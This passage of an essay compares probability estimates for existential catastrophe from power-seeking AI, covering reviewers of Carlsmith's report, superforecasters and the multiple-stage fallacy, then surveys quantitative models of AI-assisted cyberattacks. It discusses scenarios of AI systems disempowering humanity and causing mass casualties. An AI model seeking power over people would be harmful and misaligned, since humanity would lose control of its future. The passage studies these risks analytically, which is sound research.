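Twelve people reviewed the report in the first round, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Some of the spread comes from reviewers being consistently optimistic or pessimistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose total was 65%, gave a higher figure for all six premises than Ben Garfinkel, whose total was 0.4%. According to the LessWrong post that compared sceptical forecasters to a losing stock trader, reviewers who rated one premise highly tended to rate others highly too.

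That is weak evidence because the analysis covered only eleven people, used filled-in figures for premises that Soares had merged, and relied on correlations that aren't independent of one another. Its author advised readers to put almost no trust in the significance test. There are also exceptions, such as a reviewer who gave 90% to the first premise, 10% to the fourth and 90% to the fifth.

If the pattern is real, it affects how to combine the reviews. The median of the twelve totals is about 3%. Multiplying the median answers to each premise gives about 9%. The mean of the totals is about 17%, most of it from the three most worried reviewers. The mean is the right figure for a reader who thinks all twelve reviewers are equally likely to understand the problem correctly. Few readers would think that, so their choice of whose view of AI to trust matters more than their choice of average.

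### The superforecasters' estimates

In September 2022, Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the forecasting tournament, had 21 superforecasters review the report. Ten of them were experts on AI. They first worked alone, then moved to a shared platform where they could challenge one another and where other superforecasters added their estimates. Everyone could make a final revision in May 2023. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, paid for the project.

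| Premise | Carlsmith | Median, working alone | Final median |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
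| Median of the forecasters' own totals | | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% against his 21%. They gave the last three a much lower combined probability, with their final medians implying 0.5% against his 25%.

The last premise is partly an ethical question, which makes it odd to forecast. Someone who believes that AI systems might create a good future without humans in charge can assign it a low probability while expecting the same events as Carlsmith. Replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product from 0.2% to 0.5%.

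Most of the remaining disagreement is about what happens after a trillion-dollar disaster. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance that humanity would go on to lose power, Carlsmith 40% and Soares 95%. Soares thinks few AI systems would be able to do that much damage without also being able to take over completely, so the disaster would rarely be just a warning. He also expects society to fail to act on any warning it gets. As an example, he predicted that the coronavirus pandemic, which cost trillions of dollars, would not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong public reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did far less damage. He thought an AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans and perhaps to threats of war against countries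 that ignored them.

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters about the multiple-stage fallacy, specifically whether multiplying their answers gave a different total from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. The published spreadsheet has no column for their replies, but it lists each person's total beside their probabilities for the six premises. For 12 of the 21 superforecasters, the total equals the product of those probabilities, apart from rounding. Two others gave much higher totals. One gave 15% when the product was 0.4%, and the other gave 5% when the product was 0.007%.

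Those two may have been correcting for the fallacy, or counting catastrophes that don't fit the premises. The other twelve seem to have just multiplied the probabilities of the premises, so we can't tell from their totals what they would have said if asked directly.

### Which totals to compare

The final 0.2% and 1% are estimates for the same event by the same date. They differ because the 0.2% is the product of the median answers to each premise, and those medians can come from different people, so the product may not be anyone's view. The 1%, which is the median total, is therefore the better summary of what the group believed. The difference is only weak evidence about the fallacy, because when the forecasters worked alone, the product was higher than the median total.

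The superforecasters also answered a separate question that wasn't split into stages. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future by 2200. They gave only a 40% chance that AGI will exist by 2070, which brings the overall probability down to 2.4%. Comparing the 6% directly with the 1% would therefore exaggerate how much risk multiplying stages could have hidden. The gap between 1% and 2.4% could easily exist because the separate question allows 130 more years for the catastrophe to happen and includes routes that break one of Carlsmith's premises. The definitions differ too, since the same group gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070, twice its figure for AGI.

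Superforecasters also gave low figures without seeing a chain of stages in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a separate project that offers a better test of the format. Its 88 superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, while the median for experts on the subject was 3%. Extinction is a narrower outcome than Carlsmith's, because people could lose power and survive, and one participant recalled that their group hardly argued. Still, the result suggests that superforecasters' low totals come mostly from their views about AI rather than from the staged format.

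Carlsmith said the superforecasters' figures made him somewhat more sceptical of his own, but he did not move far towards them. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how relevant their record on short-range questions was to a question about 2070.

### Models of AI misuse

More recent models cover smaller harms for which some data exist. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of criminals or governments using AI in cyberattacks. Each one estimates the damage per year:

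expected damage = attackers × attacks per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

An attack has to get through several steps to succeed, so the probability of success is itself a chain. For each model, the researchers first used case studies and reports on past attacks to estimate the damage with little or no use of AI. They then estimated how much AI would change each factor, given its scores on two tests of hacking skill, Cybench and BountyBench.

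Multiplying can easily make this kind of estimate too high. Suppose 100 groups each attack 10 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success, causing $20 million of damage a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, the damage rises to about $101 million. An expert who overestimates every factor by just 20% roughly doubles the total. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so multiplying by them never raises a product, but the number of attackers and the damage they do have no such limit.

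Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. For the other models, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the model that both groups estimated, the language models' probabilities were similar to the humans', but they often predicted smaller increases in the quantities, and their estimates were less uncertain.

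In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They published the figures partly so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, as Kaufman did with cryonics.

The models handle dependence better than most of the one-person forecasts. Every factor depends on the same test scores, so a more capable AI can raise several factors at once. The simulation also runs all the factors for each expert before pooling the results, which preserves each expert's overall optimism or pessimism. Other common causes are harder to include. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that attacks can spread between connected systems and that attackers adapt to new defences. It reports proposals to use Bayesian networks, diagrams that specify which events affect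 the probability of which others. Murray and colleagues use one, but someone still has to supply the conditional probabilities.

Splitting a single step can easily leave out some of the ways an attacker could complete it. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier study of one cyberattack scenario, notes that the chance of completing a step can be split into the chance that the attacker has certain capabilities and the chance of success with them. Multiplying the two leaves out the chance that the attacker succeeds without those capabilities, which the full probability has to include. The study asked its experts about only one of the scenario's six parts, so it does not estimate the total risk.

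Murray and colleagues chose their nine scenarios to represent a much larger set, so adding up the damage from the nine would not give the total risk from AI-assisted attacks. If AI makes a new kind of attack possible, there would also be no past cases from which to estimate the starting level of damage.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) tries to apply the reactor engineers' method to AI systems in general. Assessors trace the paths from a hazard to the harm it could cause, and place their estimates in defined bands instead of giving exact figures. Bands are better suited to thin evidence, but the range widens quickly when the stages are multiplied. If three stages each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the product could be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand. The method is also harder to apply to AI systems than to pumps and valves, because an AI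 system can behave differently in a new setting and nobody can fully inspect how it works.

None of these models has a record of accurate forecasts yet. Agreement between the human experts and the language models is no substitute for one, since the language models learned from human writing and may share human mistakes. The test scores are also a weak point because they stop rising once AI can do every task in a test, so the model can't measure any further improvement.

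But cyberattacks happen every year, so researchers could publish a forecast of next year's attacks and losses and then score it. The data would be incomplete, because many victims keep quiet and attackers don't report their failures, but after a few years researchers would learn whether their estimates for each factor tend to be too high or too low. Nobody can test estimates for Carlsmith's last three premises this way without living through a disaster.
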